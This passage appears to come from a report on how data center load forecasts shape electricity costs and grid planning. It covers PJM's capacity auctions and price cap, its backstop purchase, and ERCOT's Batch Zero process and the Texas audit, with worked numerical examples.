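Georgia Power's customers take on the risk of a wrong forecast when regulators approve a power plant. In the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, a forecast can raise customers' bills even if nobody builds anything. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market there. It serves about 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., but owns no power plants or lines. Its territory includes the data centers of Northern Virginia. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) estimated that the region had about 40% of US data centers in 2025.

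### From a forecast to a price

Power plants in PJM earn money from the electricity they sell and from a capacity market, which pays them to be available in a future year. Each auction covers one delivery year, from June to May. PJM first sets a target by forecasting the region's peak load and adding a reserve margin. Plant owners and customers willing to cut their use then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. A demand curve, a published schedule of the most PJM will pay for each amount of capacity, determines how much it buys. This maximum price is high when capacity is below the target and falls as the surplus grows.

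Every accepted supplier receives the price at which the offers meet the curve, regardless of its plant's age. Utilities and retail power companies pay during the delivery year, roughly in proportion to their customers' peak demand, and pass the cost on to those customers. R Street's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* points out that the forecast feeds directly into this auction, and that the large loads utilities expect to add soon, mostly data centers, have lately had the most effect on the forecast.

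Suppose a region forecasts a peak of 100 GW and wants a 20% margin, so its target is 120 GW. If it gets exactly 120 GW, it will pay a price of $400 a day for each megawatt. That price falls by $50 for each gigawatt of surplus and rises by $50 for each gigawatt of shortfall, up to $500. Existing plants offer 124 GW at low prices, and nobody can build a new plant in time.

| Forecast peak | Target | Capacity compared with target | Price per MW-day | Cost for the year |
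|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 120 GW | 4 GW over | $200 | $9.1 billion |
| 102 GW | 122.4 GW | 1.6 GW over | $320 | $14.5 billion |
| 104 GW | 124.8 GW | 0.8 GW short | $440 | $19.9 billion |

Adding 2 GW of data centers to the forecast raises demand by 2% and the price by 60%. Customers pay $5.4 billion more for the same 124 GW of plants. The data centers pay about 2% of the total bill, or $280 million, if they open, but other customers pay that share too if they never do. The region could sell the extra 2.4 GW of capacity back in a later auction, but even at the full price of $320 per MW-day this would return only $280 million, because the forecast also raised the price of all the other capacity.

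The price is this sensitive only when supply is tight. If plants had offered 132 GW, the price would have been zero under either of the first two forecasts.

### Four expensive auctions

PJM paid $28.92 per MW-day for most of its capacity in the 2024/25 delivery year. Energy Storage Wire's *FERC Orders PJM to Open Demand Response to 24/7 Dispatch* gives a price of $269.92 for the following year. The next three auctions hit a price cap.

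| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Gap below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 in most areas | $14.7 billion | None |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | 209 MW |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | About $325 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6,831 MW |

PJM bought 138,318 MW in the July 2026 auction (PJM, 2026). At $325 per megawatt per day, a year of that capacity costs $16.4 billion, the figure in the table. Melvin and Sweeney (2026), writing for S&P Global, attribute the gap to data centers.

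PJM normally holds each auction three years before the delivery year, so that a high price can prompt companies to build new capacity. Federal regulators ordered delays while they settled disputes over the rules, and PJM has since held auctions close together to catch up, according to a commissioner's statement published by FERC. The December 2025 auction came 18 months before its delivery year. A large gas plant takes about four years to build, so no price could have brought a new one into service in time.

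The auctions brought in very little new supply. Utility Dive reports that the December auction attracted 774 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones. *AI for AI* puts new resources in the July auction at about 525 MW, or 0.4% of what PJM bought. Nearly all the money went to existing plants. Constellation Energy, for example, sold 17,950 MW in the December auction for about $2.2 billion. The same capacity would have earned $190 million at the 2024/25 price.

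Trade groups for generators told Utility Dive that the December results didn't yet reflect a wave of new investment, because plants take years to build and PJM had compressed its schedule. This is a fair defense of the generators, but it also means that customers will pay scarcity prices for several years before any new plants encouraged by those prices can ease the shortage.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers

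Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, estimates how much data centers add to the auction's cost by removing them from the forecast and recalculating the result with the same offers. In the example above, removing the 2 GW of data centers would lower the cost from $14.5 billion to $9.1 billion, so this method would attribute 37% of the cost to data centers, which make up 2% of the demand.

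Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July auction's cost to existing and forecast data centers. These data centers make up about 13% of PJM's forecast peak for that year. Over the four auctions, the report attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of the total cost.

The amount attributed to data centers has fallen even though their forecast demand has grown:

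| Delivery year | Data center demand in the forecast | Cost attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7.9 GW | $16.6 billion for both years |
| 2026/27 | 12.0 GW | |
| 2027/28 | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21.5 GW | $6.3 billion |

The price cap is one reason the later figures are smaller. It held the actual cost near $16.4 billion, while the estimated cost without data centers rose from an average of about $7 billion in the first two auctions to $10 billion in the last two. The smaller figures therefore don't show that data centers now put less strain on the market.

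PJM agrees that data centers are driving the shortage. Stu Bresler, a PJM executive, said the forecast used in December was 5,250 MW higher than the previous one, almost entirely because of data centers. But supply had also changed before the 2025/26 auction, as owners had retired plants and PJM had tightened its rules on how much each remaining plant counts toward the target.

The calculation also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers, even though lower prices might have led some to close their plants. It would give a similar answer for any other customers, since removing 21 GW of air conditioning would lower the price about as much as removing 21 GW of data centers. The monitor's method measures how much customers' bills would fall without data centers, but it doesn't show whether data centers should be responsible for the difference.

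Customers are already paying some of this money. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and the monitor estimates that it would have cost $103.40 if data centers had not raised capacity prices. A household using 12,000 kWh a year pays about $133 more a year if its supplier passes on the full difference. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of electricity itself, which rose by more than the capacity charge did.

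### What a high forecast costs

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that didn't exist yet, according to Utility Dive. Customers will start paying it in June 2027, whether or not those data centers have opened. If none of them opened, customers would have overpaid by up to $6.2 billion in that one year, and the loss would not appear as an idle power plant.

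That auction used a forecast from January 2025. A month after the auction, PJM published a new forecast that lowered the expected peak for summer 2027 by about 4 GW. Utility Dive reports that this reduced the gap for the delivery year to about 2.6 GW.

The 4 GW error probably cost customers little. The July 2025 auction had hit its price cap with a gap of only 209 MW, so a gap of 2.6 GW would almost certainly have produced the capped price too, and PJM would have bought about the same capacity. If supply had been closer to a surplus, the same error could have cost billions. At the size of the July 2026 auction, every $10 change in the daily price changes the annual total by about $500 million.

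The next auction has the same problem. PJM planned to buy capacity for 2029/30 in December 2026, about two months before it would finish a new forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's households in utility cases, objected that PJM would be buying enough to meet a target it was about to lower. Its evidence included an announcement by Exelon, which owns utilities in several PJM states and cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in July.

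### PJM's record so far

Some of the forecasts have been accurate. In May 2026, PJM (2026) compared its January 2025 forecast with the data center demand that utilities reported for July 2025.

| Area | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 5,563 MW | 4,970 MW |
| AEP (Ohio and several other states) | 1,726 MW | 1,761 MW |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 623 MW | 546 MW |
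| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 255 MW | 289 MW |
| Areas with no data centers in the forecast | 0 MW | 169 MW |
| **Total** | **8,167 MW** | **7,735 MW** |

A total of 7,727 MW excludes 8 MW observed in the Allegheny Power area. Including that 8 MW, the forecast was 5.6% too high. It was 7.9% too high across the four areas where PJM had forecast any data center demand, and 12% too high in Dominion's area alone. Underestimates in some areas partly offset overestimates in others.

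An older forecast, which PJM published in December 2023 and used for the 2025/26 auction, was about as accurate. It included 7,927 MW of data centers by the monitor's count, only 2.5% more than utilities observed in July 2025, if PJM and the monitor count data centers the same way. Customers in the first of the four expensive years were therefore paying mostly for data centers that did arrive.

This is weak evidence about 2030, because most of the data centers in the July 2025 figure were already running or nearly finished when PJM made its January forecast. If 6,500 MW was already in use, for example, PJM forecast growth of 1,667 MW and actual growth was 1,235 MW, so the growth forecast was 35% too high. A forecast of 30 GW of growth with the same percentage error would be almost 8 GW too high. The forecast used for the July 2026 auction puts data center demand at 21.5 GW by summer 2028,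 nearly three times the July 2025 level.

The growth is also moving to areas with little history of data center demand. Dominion's area had about two-thirds of PJM's data center demand in 2025 but accounts for only 36% of the forecast for 2030. PPL's area in Pennsylvania had 93 MW in July 2025, when PJM had forecast none, and accounts for about 13% of the 2030 forecast. Comparing last summer's forecast with actual demand can't reveal much about such areas. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) says PJM will publish the comparison every May, which should make it more useful as the larger projects open.

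### Stricter screening

A commentary in RTO Insider complained that PJM had barely reduced the utilities' numbers in its 2025 forecast. For 2026, the utilities submitted even larger numbers. These implied about 60 GW of data center growth by 2030, compared with 33 GW in the previous forecast, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks PJM Board to intervene to protect customers*.

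This time, as Mooney describes, PJM divided the projects into two groups. "Firm" projects had a signed service agreement or a construction commitment, and only these could raise the target in the capacity auction. All others were "non-firm." PJM generally assumed that a data center would use 70% of the power it requested and take at least three years to reach that level. For most non-firm projects, it counted no demand before 2030 and half after that. It then reduced the non-firm total further to fit national forecasts, which it thought supported up to about 30 GW of growth in its region between 2025 and 2030.

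Under these rules, a firm 1 GW data center that opened in mid-2027 and grew steadily would add about 230 MW to the forecast for summer 2028 and 700 MW by 2030. A non-firm project of the same size would add nothing in 2028 and at most 350 MW later. PJM also removed some factories that its regional economic forecast already accounted for.

PJM made exceptions for utilities with better data. It accepted a higher rate of use for AEP and did not reduce AEP's non-firm total, because AEP had already cut its requests by more than half. It treated all of Dominion's data center forecast as firm because the forecast was no larger than the demand under contract. These exceptions are reasonable, but AEP and Dominion account for 58% of the data center demand forecast for 2030, so the standard discounts apply to less than half of it.

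The new forecast, published in January 2026, lowered the expected peak for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, according to POWER Magazine. Lower forecasts for electric cars and the economy accounted for part of the cut. PJM lowered its forecast for 2031 by only 1,630 MW, and raised its forecast of growth over the next ten years from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. The screening mainly pushed demand into later years, and PJM has less evidence about which projects will open in those years.

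For the 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) planned to ask utilities for each project's owner, location and permits, and to let states review the submissions informally. It also hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to make an independent data center forecast. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead that work, are combining a count of individual projects with an analysis of the wider market, and will report how uncertain the result is. A forecast range would help regulators, but the auction still needs a single target.

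### The price cap

The cap on capacity prices came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price in the December 2025 auction would have been about $530 per MW-day instead of $333. The monitor estimates that the cap lowered the cost of that auction by $9.9 billion and saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions. The cap was due to expire before the July 2026 auction, but governors in the region wanted to keep one, and FERC approved a cap of about $325, EUCI reports.

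A cap protects customers from paying more for plants that already exist, and customers lose little by it when nobody can build new plants in time. But it can also discourage investment in plants for later years. The $2 billion, 1 GW plant in the earlier examples needs $210 million in its first year. A price of $325 would provide $119 million of that and a price of $530 would provide $193 million, with the rest coming from electricity sales. The auction also sets the price for only one year, so an investor has to guess what prices later auctions will set and later governors will allow.

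Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy Research thinks the July results prove that the system doesn't bring in new capacity. In Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Hoos warned of "an intervention doom loop." But permits, financing and a shortage of gas turbines also hold back construction, and removing the price cap would not fix these problems quickly.

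### The backstop purchase

PJM's other remedy was a one-time purchase of new supply, which it called a reliability backstop. In April 2026, it first proposed buying about 14.9 GW. In May, according to Utility Dive, its board reduced the amount to whatever gap the July auction left and moved the purchase to September. The auction left a gap of 6.831 GW.

Sellers would get contracts of up to 15 years, and PJM would pay an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. At that price, a 1 GW plant credited with its full capacity would collect $203 million a year, nearly all of the $210 million the example plant needs in its first year. The contract would make the plant much easier to finance because it would move most of the risk of a bad forecast from the investor to whoever pays PJM's bill.

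The dispute was over who would pay. PJM can charge only the utilities and retail companies that supply customers, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that state law governs how those companies divide the cost among their customers. The governors and the White House had agreed in January that data centers should bear the cost unless they bring their own capacity or agree to cut their use in a shortage. The Joint Consumer Advocates argued that PJM's early plan would still charge existing customers and could leave them with stranded costs if PJM bought too much capacity.

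PJM intended to start taking offers on September 30. The day before, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, largely because of how it divided the costs. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM then delayed the purchase.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the new version, which PJM filed on October 29. PJM would take offers in March 2027 and publish the results in May. It would divide the cost among areas in proportion to the expected growth in their firm large loads between summer 2026 and 2028/29. The utilities and retail companies responsible for these charges would have to post collateral, and any that left PJM would still owe their share.

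Under this rule, a utility that reports more growth raises its area's bill. This helps discourage inflated forecasts, since utilities elsewhere can often gain by expecting more demand. It could also lead some utilities to report too little growth, which would leave the whole region short of power.

PJM will recalculate the gap before it buys anything. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who think the gap could be as small as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts. If PJM had bought the full 6,831 MW in September, it could have committed customers to paying for 6.2 GW more than this estimate requires. At the maximum price, the excess would cost $1.26 billion a year, or almost $19 billion over 15 years, minus whatever the capacity turned out to be worth. FERC's delay, though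 unrelated to the forecasts, may have prevented the largest forecasting mistake in PJM's recent history, but PJM will have lost five months if the forecasts rise again in January.

### Should data centers bring their own supply?

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants data centers to buy capacity in a separate auction. Its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) argues that leaving new data centers in the regular auctions would by definition impose large costs on all other customers.

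The earlier example shows why this appeals to other customers. Taking the 2 GW of data centers out of the regular auction would lower the price from $320 to $200 and everyone else's bill from $14.2 billion to $9.1 billion, a saving of $5.1 billion. The data centers would pay $490 million a year for 2.4 GW of new capacity at $555, about $200 million more than their share of the joint auction.

Most of that saving would come from the owners of existing plants, who would no longer receive the higher price. Borenstein regards such transfers between buyers and sellers as a normal part of markets, but acknowledges in the Energy Institute Blog that how much and how fast data centers are growing might justify different treatment. Customers in PJM have another reason to object, since they have so far received almost no new supply for the high price they pay.

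Data centers can also bring their own capacity without a special auction. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that the company supplying a data center can contract with a new plant or battery elsewhere in the region, or pay other customers to use less electricity. PJM has started matching data centers with developers of such projects, and any capacity they sign up reduces the backstop purchase.

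Borenstein calls the idea promising but complicated. In most hours, a new data center has little effect on wholesale prices, so the new supply needs to be available in the few hours when the system is short of power. A solar farm could produce as much electricity in a year as the data center uses and still supply none on a winter evening.

New supply may also arrive years after the data center it is meant to serve. *AI for AI* puts the wait for a new gas turbine at five to seven years, so a data center that opens in two years would draw on other customers' supply in the meantime unless it agreed to cut its use. PJM has proposed to impose such cuts on large new customers that don't bring their own supply.

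It is also hard to tell whether a contract adds supply. If a data center signs a contract with a plant that the owner would have built anyway, the region gains a customer but no extra capacity. To rule this out, a regulator has to predict whether the owner would have built the plant without the contract. But a strict test could exclude plants that need the contract to get a loan, which are the plants the policy is meant to produce.

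## Sorting real projects from speculative ones in Texas, 2022 to 2026

Texas has no capacity market, so an inflated forecast doesn't raise bills there as directly as it can in PJM. The greater risk is that customers pay for unneeded power lines, because the state spreads transmission costs over all of them. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has to plan transmission from a queue of proposed projects that nobody expects developers to build in full. By mid-2026, the queue held more than 438 GW of large loads, which ERCOT defines as sites above 75 MW. Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand is 91 GW, set on July 22, 2026, Utility Dive reports.

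### A queue five times the record peak

The 2022 figure below comes from *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* on lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's slide presentations. The next two figures come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the last two come from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Date | Large loads in the queue |
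|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| April 2026 | 446 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW |

Part of the jump in early 2026 came from developers filing paperwork. In March, ERCOT added 137 newly received requests, averaging about 1 GW each. A developer could join the queue by submitting an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

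ERCOT's April report shows how few of these projects had got far:

| Status in April 2026 | Power |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW |
| Approved to connect but not operating | 3.2 GW |
| Observed operating | 5.9 GW |

ERCOT had approved about 9.1 GW, or 2% of the queue, and had seen 5.9 GW in use. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating site at its highest recorded demand, and the sites may have peaked at different times, so 5.9 GW may overstate their combined demand at any one time. The March figures compiled by lli-radar put operating load at only 3.9 GW out of a similar total. Developers are unlikely to have opened 2 GW in a month, so the two reports probably measured operation differently.

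### Late and half full

According to ERCOT evidence reported by RMI, large loads due to open between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and data centers reached only about half of the power they had requested.

In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT delayed contracted projects by 180 days and counted half of the requested power. If a 1 GW data center was due to open in mid-March 2030, ERCOT would assume it opened in mid-September, after the usual summer peak, so it would add nothing to the 2030 peak and 500 MW to the 2031 peak. Partly because of these adjustments, ERCOT's forecast for 2030 included only 37% of the power customers had requested. Forecast demand still rose steeply, by 60 GW by 2031 according to the headline of RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025).

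These rates may not hold for the projects now in the queue. By October 2025, the queue included 80 projects with requests for more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, published by the organization that monitors the reliability of the Texas grid. A campus of that size often needs new transmission lines, which could delay it by much more than 220 days. The average delay also excludes projects that never open, so planners can't use it to estimate how many will fail.

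The 50% figure could also be too low. A data center that opened in 2024 may still have been filling with computers when ERCOT measured its power use. PJM assumes 70%, and PG&E found 67% in California. On 65 GW of requests, the difference between 50% and 70% is 13 GW, about a seventh of Texas's record peak demand.

### The 368 GW forecast

In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 278 GW of peak demand in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. Its rules required it to build the forecast from figures supplied by the utilities that own the power lines. ERCOT officials immediately said the forecast was probably too high, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026). In a later newsletter, ERCOT (2026) acknowledged that few people in the industry considered the forecast credible for planning.

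Past construction rates support their doubts. Texas would have to add about 62 GW a year to go from 91 GW in 2026 to 278 GW in 2029. BloombergNEF estimates that the whole US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year. ABC13 reports that large loads accounted for over 250 GW of the 2032 forecast. If 90% of that were data centers at $40 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $9 trillion.

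In May, ERCOT asked the Public Utility Commission of Texas to let it replace the forecast. Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two methods. The first, a historical realization rate, would discount later projects based on how many of the data centers and similar projects due by March 1, 2026 had opened. The second would count only projects that qualified for Batch Zero, a new process for deciding which large loads can connect.

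ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, although it would not have the numbers until August. It argued that the industry had examined the Batch Zero rules more closely than the old forecasting criteria, and that the process would produce a plan for building power lines. The commission agreed on June 18 and told ERCOT to use only the most advanced Batch Zero projects, known as base load. Commissioners said this would ground planning in "actual numbers." The change replaces a guess based on old projects with evidence about current ones, but that evidence mainly concerns whether a developer will build. It is much weaker evidence of how much power the finished site will use.

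### How Batch Zero works

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. Each new project could change the flows on the surrounding lines and invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, which ERCOT then had to repeat. Under Batch Zero, it studies all qualifying projects together, after sorting them into three groups:

- **Base load** has already completed the required studies. It keeps the capacity those studies gave it.
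- **Studied load** has completed some of the work. ERCOT will decide how much power the grid can supply to each project in each year from 2028 to 2032, so a developer may get all of its request, part of it, or a place in a later batch.
- **Excluded load** has to wait for a future batch. Applications for the next one open in summer 2027.

Many of the entry requirements come from Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law covering loads of 75 MW and above. Under the law, for example, the utility AEP Texas requires a developer to show that it controls its site and can pay, to fund construction in advance, to pay for an ERCOT study, and to disclose its planned power sources and any overlapping requests.

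Some projects must meet much stricter requirements to qualify as base load. Depending on how the project qualifies, a developer may have to swear that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed binding contracts with builders, obtained local approvals and confirmed who will use the site. The last condition is aimed at a common kind of speculation, in which a developer secures land and power before looking for a tenant.

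Developers of most large loads also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, according to *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW campus, a large sum for a small developer but only about an eighth of the $420 million per gigawatt that SB Energy agreed to pay for transmission in Ohio. Developers have to make a further financial commitment around June 2027, after they learn how much power they can have.

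Before applications closed, the data company Enverus expected only 55 projects, with 21.7 GW, to get into Batch Zero (Haubert (2026), in *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT expected more than 100 GW. By July 28, about 205 GW appeared eligible, ERCOT's chief executive told state legislators (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). The figures in his chart appear to divide as follows:

| Preliminary status | Projects | Power |
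|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

Batch Zero's rules removed more than half of the requested power, much as a small fee and proof of site control did in Ohio. But the remaining requests still totaled more than twice the record peak demand, so the rules filtered out much less than Enverus had expected. Counting only contracted projects doesn't produce a believable total either. AEP Texas alone says it has 41 GW of contracted load that meets the requirements of Senate Bill 6 and is due by 2030.

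The base-load group shows why the commission might have done better to combine the two corrections. If all 65 GW drew its full request, the Texas peak would rise from 91 to 156 GW, ignoring other growth and any base load already operating. If it drew half, the peak would be about 123 GW, close to the 120 GW that the consulting firm Ascend Analytics forecasts for 2030. But counting only base load leaves out the 114 GW of studied load. If a fifth of that opened by 2032 and drew half its request, the forecast would be another 11 GW too low.

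### The governor's audit

On August 3, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of data centers seeking to connect. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no data center project could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines permission to switch on.

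ERCOT divided the work into two reviews, which it described to the commission on August 20 (ERCOT, 2026). In the first, ERCOT checks whether projects meet the Batch Zero rules. Developers originally supported many of their claims with sworn statements alone, but ERCOT can now ask for purchase orders, building contracts, bank confirmations and proof of a customer, and can inspect some sites. It will disqualify projects that fail or don't respond. In the second, it collects information about effects on communities, such as water use. This review also covers smaller sites, and ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers in all (Weber, 2026, in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

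The check on contracts should make the forecast more reliable. The answers to the water questions are little help in predicting whether a developer will build, though they may matter a great deal to a town.

The pause also held up the projects least likely to be speculative. Seventeen data centers and cryptocurrency mines due to connect by the end of 2026 had completed every step except ERCOT's final approval. Their combined peak over five years is 6.6 GW, more than all the large loads ERCOT had observed operating in April. A narrower order could have let them connect while ERCOT examined the rest. ERCOT did limit the pause's effect on projects due in early 2027 by getting the commission's permission to include them in its regular stability studies before their final classification.

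On September 3, ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects. It attached conditions, such as passing the audit or correcting a technical model, and did not publish a total for each group. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) that developers had as little as three business days to dispute a decision.

At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page still listed verification as a step to complete before final classification. ERCOT planned to file its findings on December 10, a week before the commission was to discuss them. The revised forecast depends on the final base-load figure, so ERCOT still had no replacement for its 368 GW forecast almost eight months after publishing it. The commission had also let ERCOT skip its usual regional transmission plan for 2026 to concentrate on Batch Zero, so a long delay to Batch Zero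 would delay planning for the whole grid.

### Planning lines for projects that may not come

Even a good filter leaves planners unsure which projects will arrive. Suppose a 1 GW data center has a 50% chance of opening. A planner who builds for the average will provide a 500 MW connection, which is useless if the data center never opens and half the necessary size if it does. If two such projects could share a corridor, there is a 75% chance that at least one will need 1 GW from it. So it can make sense to strengthen the shared corridor early and wait to build each project's own connection.

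Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a planning model. Each proposed data center *i* has a known location and size and opens with probability pᵢ. With seven projects there are 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations. If the projects are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of pᵢ for each project that opens and 1 − pᵢ for each one that doesn't. The planner chooses a set of line upgrades, *u*, to minimize:

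**C(u) + Σ πₛ × Qₛ(u)**

Here C is the yearly cost of the upgrades, πₛ is the probability of combination *s*, and Qₛ is the cost of unmet demand in that case. The model calculates Qₛ by running the power system as well as the lines allow and charging $10,000 for each megawatt-hour the grid fails to deliver.

The main test uses a simplified network of 21 points, loosely based on the mid-Atlantic grid, with seven proposed data centers of 3 GW each. In one example, five each have an 80% chance of opening and the other two each have a 10% chance. The most likely outcome is that exactly those five open, but its probability is only 27%.

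Upgrades for all seven projects cost $43.6 million a year. Upgrades for only the five likely projects cost $3.3 million, but if one particular unlikely project also opens, the grid falls 121,000 megawatt-hours short, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. The probability-weighted plan costs $18.5 million and reduces that loss to about $56 million. If that project has a 10% chance of opening, the reduction is worth an average of about $116 million a year, far more than the extra $15 million for lines.

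Dong and colleagues then repeated the test with 397 sets of probabilities. They also evaluated each plan with probabilities it wasn't designed for, to see what happens when planners misjudge the projects. The last column below shows the averages recalculated with lines costing ten times as much and the plans unchanged.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Lines | Unmet demand | Total | Total with wrong probabilities | Total with lines ten times as expensive |
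|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for every project | 44 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 436 |
| Build for projects with at least an 80% chance | 8 | 492 | 499 | 701 | 567 |
| At least a 50% chance | 16 | 203 | 220 | 447 | 368 |
| At least a 30% chance | 28 | 44 | 73 | 217 | 327 |
| Weigh all combinations | 26 | 5 | 31 | 37 | 268 |

The probability-weighted plan minimizes total cost, so it was bound to have the lowest total when the probabilities were right. Better evidence is that when the probabilities were wrong, it still cost less on average than every alternative, and less than building for every project in 82% of cases. Its lines also cost slightly less than those in the plan with a 30% cutoff, yet it left much less demand unmet, so the advantage came from choosing better places to build. A smaller test on a 24-point network gave a similar ranking.

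The costs in the main test strongly favor building. In the model, lines for 21 GW of data centers cost less than $44 million a year. The transmission for SB Energy's 10 GW Ohio campus costs $4.2 billion, and an 8% return on that alone would be $336 million a year. Building for every project looks much worse when lines are more expensive, as the last column shows. The model also treats unmet demand as a blackout. In practice, a grid operator would usually make a data center wait, which may cost less than $10,000 per megawatt-hour.

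Dong and colleagues also treat the projects as independent, which ignores the risk of a general slump in AI investment. They leave out generation costs and line failures. The planner has to supply the probabilities, and Texas doesn't yet have good ones for gigawatt-scale projects.

Batch Zero resembles the cutoff plans in that ERCOT includes some projects in its study and excludes others. But ERCOT will ask developers for money after the study and before it publishes the final transmission plan in fall 2027. If the weaker projects drop out then, planners will have fewer combinations of projects to prepare for. ERCOT could still test the plan against the failure of several committed projects.

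### What a strict filter gets wrong

Great Britain has had a similar surge, with large electricity users holding or seeking 125 GW of connections by June 2025, up from 41 GW the previous November, according to the regulator, Ofgem. Britain had already reformed its queue for power plants to consider both whether a project was ready and whether the country needed it, but large users only had to show they were ready, chiefly by controlling land. In early 2026, Ofgem began consulting on stricter entry tests, while the government wanted to prioritize strategically important projects, including those in its designated AI Growth Zones. Texas's Batch Zero ranks projects by maturity without judging their value. Ranking them by importance could direct scarce capacity to more useful projects, but officials would have to predict which projects will be more useful.

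Tests of maturity can also reject real projects. A tenant might not sign a lease until the developer can promise a date for power, and the developer might be unable to get a date without a tenant. ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) records that, during the drafting of Batch Zero, a group of large power buyers asked ERCOT to drop the contracting requirement for base load. Developers can also fail on paperwork. Only about 18% of the first 290 technical models ERCOT reviewed were acceptable on first submission, although developers had 24 days to fix them. Of 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, ERCOT planned to consider 11, most of them about the deadline for posting security.

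Suppose developers apply to connect 200 GW of projects but would build only 60 GW of them. A loose filter that accepts 90% of the real projects and 20% of the others would approve 82 GW, including 28 GW that would never be built. A strict filter that accepts 70% of the real projects and 5% of the others would approve 49 GW, including 7 GW that would never be built. Compared with the loose filter, the strict one avoids building lines for 21 GW of projects that would never be built, but it delays 12 GW more of real data centers. If lines cost $420 million per gigawatt and the lines for unbuilt projects would sit idle, the strict filter saves $8.8 billion. It is the better choice if the delay costs less than about $735 million for each additional gigawatt of real projects delayed.

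BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If the cost covers all of that capacity, it comes to about $300 million per gigawatt, well below the break-even point in the example. A developer that misses Batch Zero could lose much more, because it can't apply again until summer 2027. Developers would bear most of the cost of delay, while all Texas customers would pay for unused lines, so the two groups will disagree about how strict the filter should be.

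Developers may also avoid Batch Zero by building sites between 25 and 75 MW, which don't go through it and weren't subject to the pause on connections. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size were seeking nearly 9 GW in total, about as much as all the large loads ERCOT had approved.

Until Batch Zero, Texas did not hold transmission capacity for projects, Vegas told legislators at a hearing covered by Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers held a hearing on data centers*. Under the new process, accepting a speculative project as base load can also leave less capacity for a stronger one. Developers that fail to commit by the 2027 deadline should lose their place, but by then ERCOT will already have told the other projects how much power they can have.

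## How power shortages and surpluses affect AI computing, 2023 to 2026

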